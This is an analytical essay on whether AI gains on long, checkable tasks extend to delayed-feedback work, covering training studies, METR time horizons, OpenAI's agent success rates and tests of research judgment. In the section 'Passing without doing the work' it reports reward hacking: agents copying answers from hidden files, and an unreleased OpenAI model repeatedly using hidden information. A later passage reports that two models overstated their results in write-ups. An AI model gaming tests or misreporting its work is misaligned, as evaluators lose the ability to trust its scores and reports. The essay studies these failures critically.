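Models trained on deeper problems could also solve problems deeper than any they had seen. But in the richest logic, the two models trained on the deepest problems, up to 12 and 14 levels, did no better than guessing at about three times those depths. Each further extension needed more training. Six leading models tested without any special training all got much worse as the problems got deeper.

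Training on the richest logic also raised average scores on eight mathematics and general reasoning tests from 49.4% to 60.1%, while scores from training on the simpler logics levelled off at around 52%. This supports Amodei's emphasis on varied data. It also suggests that more practice on the same simple steps won't teach a model everything it needs for work with a richer structure.

### Where length changes what a model sees

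Some experiments found almost no transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models to process tables of data in a set order by calling tools. At each step the model chose between two possible actions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations of four-step jobs, completed all 20 new jobs of that length, but only 5 of 20 eight-step jobs and no 16-step jobs.

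Length hurt the model indirectly, by filling its input with tables as a job went on. On 16-step jobs, its choices after the fourth step were no better than a coin toss. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, the same model completed all 20 of the jobs with eight steps and 18 of the 20 with 16 steps. Training directly on 16-step jobs worked nearly as well, with 17 of 20 completed.

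Hiding the irrelevant tables solves part of the problem for the model, because somebody has to know which ones are irrelevant. Experienced engineers are valuable partly because they know which of a project's thousands of documents matter to a decision. Scaling may help. A newer model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of the 20 longest jobs with all tables visible and no special training, while an older model with 8 billion completed none. But the two models differ in more than size, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

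Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found a similar split in models that look for the shortest route on a map. The models did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't enable the models to solve longer routes, and neither did extra computation at run time.

*Reasoning Cache*, by contrast, got good results by splitting long reasoning into shorter stretches. The model reasons for a while, writes a summary and continues from it. *Reasoning Cache* trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem, then gave it 512,000 tokens in testing. Its score on a 2025 mathematics contest rose from 40% to 70%. The method relies on good summaries, which, like an agent's notes, would be harder to write for a power plant.

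*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer examples made agents more persistent, which helped them recover from errors but also led them to keep tinkering with work that was already good enough. On one simple task, an agent trained on shorter records succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained on records twice as long succeeded in three. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but in its failed runs on another simple task, the more persistent agent often broke a working program while correcting the formatting.

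### Tasks that last for hours

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 106-billion-parameter model, also called KLong, whose task is closer to real work. The model reads a machine-learning research paper and writes the code to reproduce it. A complete attempt can take about 12 hours, which the researchers considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers first had KLong imitate thousands of attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long to fit in KLong's context, so they cut them into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of each. Training on these pieces raised the average length of KLong's own attempts from 115 turns to 733, and its score on a benchmark called PaperBench from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit, then raised the score to 62.6.

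The second gain shows that practice on attempts cut short can improve performance on the full task. But about 70% of the total improvement came from imitating a model that could already do the full task and still scored higher than KLong, at 69.8. To use this method for power plants, developers would need a model that could already do that work. Liu and colleagues also found that KLong improved at fixing software bugs and at machine-learning engineering, although its training centred on reproducing papers.

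KLong's rewards came from another language model, which graded the code against a detailed list of criteria. These grades are less reliable than pass/fail tests, but they can be given to unfinished work, so the researchers could stop attempts early and still learn from them. The criteria came from papers whose results were already known.

### Length without delay or scarcity

These studies use "long" in different senses. Chen and colleagues warn that research on agents often confuses the length of a task with how much text a model can take in and with how long it keeps information.

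| Study | What gets longer | Range | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, lock task | Moves in a fixed order | 256 to 4,096 | Already in the data |
| Kim and colleagues, Sudoku | Cells to fill | Up to 45 | At the end of the puzzle |
| Motwani and colleagues | Linked word problems in one answer | 1 to 8 | After the answer |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, richest logic | Levels of reasoning | Up to 14 in training | After the answer |
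| Nie and colleagues | Tool calls | 4 to 16 | A correct action for each step |
| Liu and colleagues | Hours and turns | About 12 hours, 700 turns | When time runs out |

Except in KLong, a computer could score every task exactly and immediately, and the researchers could generate as many examples as they needed. The experiments therefore test task length, but not delayed feedback or scarce data. KLong comes closest to testing delay, but its developers found a 12-hour wait unworkable, and a seven-year project lasts about 5,000 times as long.

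The closest result on scarcity comes from another experiment in *h1*. Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of training examples constant but used more short chains and fewer long ones. When the shift towards short chains was mild, the model did as well as before but needed more computation. More computation can therefore make up for some missing long examples, at least when the long tasks consist of short ones joined together.

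A better test would use a simulated industry. Each simulation would have its own invented rules about which parts wear out, which designs work together and which suppliers can be trusted, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. A project would take 300 linked decisions. Cheap component tests would give quick but incomplete information, and the full result would come only at the end.

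The researchers could then vary scarcity and delay separately while keeping project length fixed. To vary scarcity, they would let the model learn from the results of 40, 400 or 4,000 finished projects. To vary delay, they would change how many projects the model had to start before it saw any results. The model could correct its approach 99 times if 400 projects were split into 100 rounds of four, but only once if they were split into two rounds. Each version would need models of several sizes, with and without unlimited practice on short parts of the work. Testing each model on 200 new projects would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points at two standard errors.

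If scaling closes the gap, larger models should need fewer finished projects and fewer rounds of projects to reach a given success rate. Their advantage over smaller models should also be greater than when the same work gives immediate results. If the critics are right about data, larger models should need almost as many finished projects as smaller ones. Delay could remain a problem even if scarcity were solved, because larger models might still need about as many rounds, and developers would have to wait for the projects in each round to finish.

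## What benchmarks of task length measure and show

Most of the training experiments used small models and puzzles. METR has the longest record for the best commercial models, with time horizons measured for models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019. On METR's tasks, time horizons have grown quickly and fairly regularly.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. METR says it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's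 estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

METR then tries a new model on a small practice set and chooses a harness for it. The agent makes six separate attempts at every task in the main set, each with a limit on time and tokens, and software scores the results.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve has a simple form if success is expressed as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task that takes a person time *t*,

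odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks, ten of each length, six times each. (The results are invented.)

| Length for a person | Successful attempts | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
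|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 of 60 | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 40 of 60 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20 of 60 | 33% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 7 of 60 | 12% | 11% |

The best fit has an *h* of two hours and a *b* of almost exactly 1, so the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. The curve crosses 80% at about half an hour. No task in the example takes either of those times, and both time horizons come from the curve, so METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails.

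An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeds evidently depends largely on something other than task length.

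### From one hour to a working week

METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, covered 170 tasks and 13 models. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the tasks ranged from picking out a suspicious file, which takes a few seconds, to speeding up code for graphics chips, which takes eight hours. GPT-2 failed every task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people almost an hour. METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

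In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, including these five:

| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval for 1.1 |
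|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Changing the tasks lowered the older models' results and raised the newer ones', which made recent progress look faster:

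| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, 1.1 | Growth in a year, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The second row shows why some accounts give a doubling time of about four months and others seven. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to the original plot, but METR's headline figure at the time was seven months.

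In METR's 2025 data, an exponential curve fitted the trend in task length much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR didn't adopt an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. At that stage, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the curve's ceiling.

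The new suite soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

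A rough calculation shows that 31 long tasks are too few to estimate a model's time horizon precisely. If a model can do about half of all such tasks, the share it can do in a random sample of 31 has a standard error of nine percentage points. With the curve from the worked example, an error twice that size would roughly halve or double the estimated time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

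The update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year, and that the best models' horizons are near a working week. This doubling time is within the interval that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023, so it isn't strong evidence of a further acceleration.

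The best models have more room to improve on another benchmark, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. The best pass rate was 28.3% on its first version in July 2026 and 48.1% on its second in October. The two versions use different tasks, which may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show how much the models improved. If the tasks had been identical, the curve from the worked example would imply a time horizon 2.3 times as long after three months.

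In Ord's original half-life model, the hazard rate halves each time the time horizon doubles, and it has kept halving for seven years on METR's tasks. But METR plots time horizons against release dates, and over those years developers also spent more on computing, changed their training methods and improved their harnesses, so the trend can't show how much improvement a given amount of extra scaling would produce.

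### How reliable the human times are

Measurements of task length become less certain as tasks get longer. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the other 26. The first version had measured times for six of its 14 tasks of that length, so the share with measured times fell from 43% to 16% as the number of long tasks more than doubled.

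Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of labor. Three attempts at each of 31 forty-hour tasks would take 3,720 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, even if nobody failed.

METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the work. Its contractors come to each task without background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A person who had maintained the same software for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. But METR averages only successful attempts, which can make a task look easier than it was. If two people finish in two and eight hours and a third gives up after twelve, the third attempt doesn't count.

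*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. If every human time were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour time horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

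The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every time horizon by that factor, so it does not change their growth rate. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the November rate.

An error that changes with task length would matter more. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and it would have underestimated how fast time horizons were growing. Experts could cause the opposite error by overestimating how long the longest tasks would take.

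Even with accurate times, a tenfold increase in task length may be a bigger step for a model at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. His method estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises with length between two and 30 minutes, but rises about as METR assumes outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

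Models crossed this flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes by Lee's figures, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes. That may explain part of the apparent speed-up since 2023. But progress stayed fast after time horizons passed 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and their time horizons in Time Horizon 1.1 imply a doubling every 3.7 months.

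### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also sometimes pass an automatically scored test without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might find the expected answers in a hidden file and copy them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of this in its records. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary.

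Models have continued to cheat in METR's evaluations. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a report that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information on difficult evaluations.

The effect on a time horizon depends on which successes the reviewers reject. If, in the worked example, they reject ten of the 20 successes on four-hour tasks and four of the seven on 16-hour tasks, the 50% time horizon falls from two hours to about 85 minutes, while the 80% time horizon stays close to half an hour. The 50% time horizon, which is the one most people quote, is therefore more vulnerable to cheating on long tasks.

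Reviewers can miss cheating as well, especially on longer attempts, which leave more to read. They can also be too strict, since a shortcut the task's designer didn't foresee may be legitimate. For a power plant, the equivalent of a hidden answer file might be a design that passes every inspection but wears out early. A reviewer reading the design records might not notice the flaw.

### Messy tasks and the 50% bar

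Nathan Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong graph. METR had scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating that as the main result, because METR said that these features captured some of the difference between its tasks and difficult real work.

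METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Lee says the tasks omit work that depends on other people's work, goals that change along the way, and disagreement about whether the result is any good.

Witkin's objection is stronger about how capable AI is than about how fast it improves. The March 2025 comparison stopped at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a low success rate at one time does not rule out rapid improvement afterwards. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons differed. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If horizons in easy and difficult fields grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays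 constant.

Parallel trends are less certain for work that is hard to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where software can easily check answers. A fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The November update also included judgment tasks, on which METR found models weaker than on coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

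In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, argues that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure it. He also argues that Mythos had not exhausted METR's tasks, because requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room for improvement. He notes that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, whereas METR's tasks last a day or two at most.

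METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which can be far shorter than the 50% ones. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that METR's first estimates for that model were four hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so the newer model had become better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. Its 80% horizon was 9% of its 50% horizon, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

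The difference didn't last. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours, about a quarter of its 50% time horizon. METR changed its tasks and corrected a curve-fitting mistake between the two measurements, so the earlier 27 minutes and the four hours aren't strictly comparable. Still, METR finds that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

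METR has no direct evidence for that expectation at 99%. It says that measuring a 99% time horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. Extending the curve to 99% doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons imply a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds, but the same 50% time horizon with the steeper curve from the worked example would imply about three minutes.

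So Marcus is right that the graph shows little about high reliability. His suggestion that the trend might not continue at that level is plausible but equally untested. How much reliability a project needs also depends on how many mistakes can be made without ruining it, which METR's pass-or-fail scores don't measure.

Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and from better harnesses, not from larger models. METR changed its software when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which allows a partial test of this claim. On the new tasks, each of three models had almost the same time horizon with two harnesses, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. In a separate comparison on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the older harness. Both harnesses gave the models tools, so neither comparison shows how well the models would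 do without them.

### Hours of work without years of waiting

Neither the 50% nor the 80% time horizon measures feedback delay. METR says that the roughly 1,000 attempts needed to evaluate a model should in theory take about a day, although technical problems usually stretch this to a week or two. No task can therefore include a wait of much more than a day. An agent working on a forty-hour programming task can run its code at any time and see within minutes whether a change helped.

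METR can also reset every task and run it six times from the same starting point. The agent doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, but its developers could have trained it on millions of similar problems. Success on a new programming task therefore shows that the agent can use what it learned from plentiful data, not that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of work from forty examples.

METR has measured the length of checkable tasks that models can complete, and found that it doubles every few months. There is no matching series for large projects with delayed results, so the data don't show whether the gap between the two, measured as a ratio, is shrinking, constant or growing.

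Such a series would be hard to produce with METR's method. Before testing any model, METR would have to pay several teams to carry out the same three-year project, then see which succeeded. If the November doubling time held, time horizons on checkable tasks would grow about a thousandfold during those three years. METR could estimate the human times instead, but people are poor at estimating how long large projects take, as the overruns in Flyvbjerg's collection show.

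## Do gains on checkable tasks reach research judgment and everyday research work?

AI research falls between METR's programming tasks and a power plant project. Experiments produce results within hours or weeks rather than years, but researchers have no automatic test for which experiment deserves the computing power. The work is also close to the coding that models have been trained on most, so if skill at checkable tasks spreads to judgment tasks anywhere, it should do so here. AI companies use their own models for this work every day and have begun to publish how often the models succeed.

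### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested models on judgment as well as on longer programming tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

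Even so, models are improving at the design task. A year earlier METR rated their work "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". A design can apparently reach that bar even if a researcher wouldn't use it. Time horizons on programming tasks grew about tenfold in a year, but nobody can say whether the change in verbal ratings represents a larger or smaller improvement. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

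Part of the difficulty is that grading takes researchers' time. Software can score a thousand programming attempts overnight, but a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it would measure anything worth knowing. This also makes such tasks hard to use for reinforcement learning.

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. If they rejected half at every task length, an agent that passed every test would still satisfy them only 50% of the time. To reach 80%, agents would also have to learn what maintainers want.

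### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 covers real work that its researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories overlap.

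| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Code for inference (running finished models) and serving | 25% |

Agents do much better at communication than at inference code, even though an engineer can run inference code to test it and nobody can test a status report automatically. This suggests that quick checking doesn't decide everything. But the tasks may also differ in length, since looking at a training run's progress could take minutes and rewriting a serving system could take days. A mediocre summary may also count as a success, while serving code with one mistake may not work at all.

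For an earlier report, in September, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcome of each work session and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. The analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 sessions succeeded, 47 failed and 13 had no clear result, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. The excluded sessions probably call for the most judgment, so even data from real work can lean towards checkable tasks. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the newer figures may treat such sessions differently.

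Researchers also changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate. The table shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. Increasing monitoring from a fifth of requests to half would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the model. Monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points to produce the whole 23-point rise, which seems a lot for seven months.

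The reported rates could instead understate the improvement if the tasks in each length band became harder. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often as agents improved.

In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks without help, because the system works under direction and being able to do a task doesn't mean usually succeeding at it.

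Agents contributed much less to deciding what to work on. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the pretraining researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

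These are a few people's recollections, and the change between September and November may not lead to anything. But it appeared in pretraining research, where a team can test an idea on a small model and measure the error. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas for long.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Google has published a similar chart of how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, though for only one period. Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, used both companies' data to estimate 80% time horizons for everyday research work. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Based on benchmarks, he would have expected roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

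Several of Naam's choices affect these ratios. He extrapolated the benchmark time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, instead of using measured ones. His rule of thumb was that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests, which narrowed the gap. But ambiguous requests are a normal part of research, so this adjustment removes some of the difference between real work and benchmarks.

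The largest uncertainty is whose time the estimates measure. METR times skilled outsiders, and Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the work well could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for their own experienced staff, a tenfold correction would reduce the ratios from 33 and 41 to about three and four. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about a year and a half, while a threefold or fourfold gap is six or seven months.

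Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more, because a constant error in the human times would not affect it. He found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's success rates for its two length bands allow a rough check with METR's curve. Taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these values:

| | March | October | Growth |
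|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.9-fold in seven months. On these figures, the gap between benchmarks and everyday work tripled at 80% success but grew by only about half at 50%, so Naam's conclusion depends heavily on using the 80% threshold. The 80% horizon is also the less certain of the two, because it is far shorter than two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the shorter band.

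The 80% time horizon barely moved because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. This could happen if agents fail at some kinds of work whatever the task's length. If those kinds make up a fifth of requests, agents can't reliably exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks, however good they become at the rest. The 80% time horizon would then hardly respond to progress on other kinds of work, but it could jump once agents learned the kinds they had been failing at.

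### Tests of research judgment that disagree

Success at work also depends on tools, instructions and knowledge of a company's code. Other researchers have tried to test judgment more directly, and their results conflict.

The most favourable result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts, with the best attempt chosen separately for each task. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best experts three or four months before Opus 5.5 reached its score.

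*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) found much weaker judgment. Models had to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The standard error is about five percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, but the shortfall against people is too large to be chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one below it, so there is no sign that general progress in AI has raised scores on this task.

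*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested two models on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

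In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues describe giving agents entire projects. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main research questions, and the agents received thousands of dollars in credits to investigate them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results in July 2026 and rejected both.

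| Test | What the model had to do | Could it learn from experiments? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Choose experiments and interpret them | Yes | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| *TASTE* | Pick the better of two proposals | No | 60% agreement with experts, near chance for newer models |
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method | Yes | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
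| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Yes | The papers' authors rejected both answers |

The difference between *TasteVal* and *TASTE* fits the idea that models need feedback. In *TasteVal*, a poor experiment wastes some computing power, but its result helps the model choose the next one. In *TASTE*, the model has to judge a proposal before anyone carries it out, which is closer to choosing a cooling system. But a lack of feedback can't explain the other two failures, because those agents could run experiments too. They also had to come up with a new idea or decide what would count as a convincing answer.

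The tests also set different standards. Epoch AI compared models with a human method that people had found good enough to adopt or publish. Most researchers who try to invent a training method don't produce one that good, so a model could fail this test and still match a typical researcher. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would turn out better. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covered two projects, which are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way.

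The results may also differ because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed Epoch AI's test. If efficiency at choosing experiments really doubles every three months, a few months could explain much of the gap. But the rerun of *TASTE* used newer models and still found no improvement. The simplest explanation is that choosing the next experiment has become a checkable skill, because a developer can score it by how much computing power it saves, while judging an idea before there are any results has not.

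METR (2026) describes similar problems with evidence from efforts to train GPT-2 faster. Models may already have read about the ideas they propose, people see only the ideas that worked, and a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with over 100 billion. Some ideas do carry over to larger models. The Muon optimizer, which adjusts a model's parameters during training, is used in large commercial models such as Kimi K2. But finding out which ideas will carry over takes a large training run, so even in AI research the most important choices tend to have the slowest and most expensive feedback.

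### Research that sped up anyway

The best evidence that models can speed up research more than a little, even if they lack judgment, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

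The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose results Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had scores for three internal models stronger than any the public had seen, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause of the speedup. The roughly 15 interviews it held and the staff surveys it saw were also consistent with a doubling of pace.

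METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for an increase of roughly 0.7 times the old pace, and everything else for 0.2. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The redactions went well beyond that estimate. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can partly check the index result but have to take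 the attribution largely on trust. The study also had no control group, since nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI.

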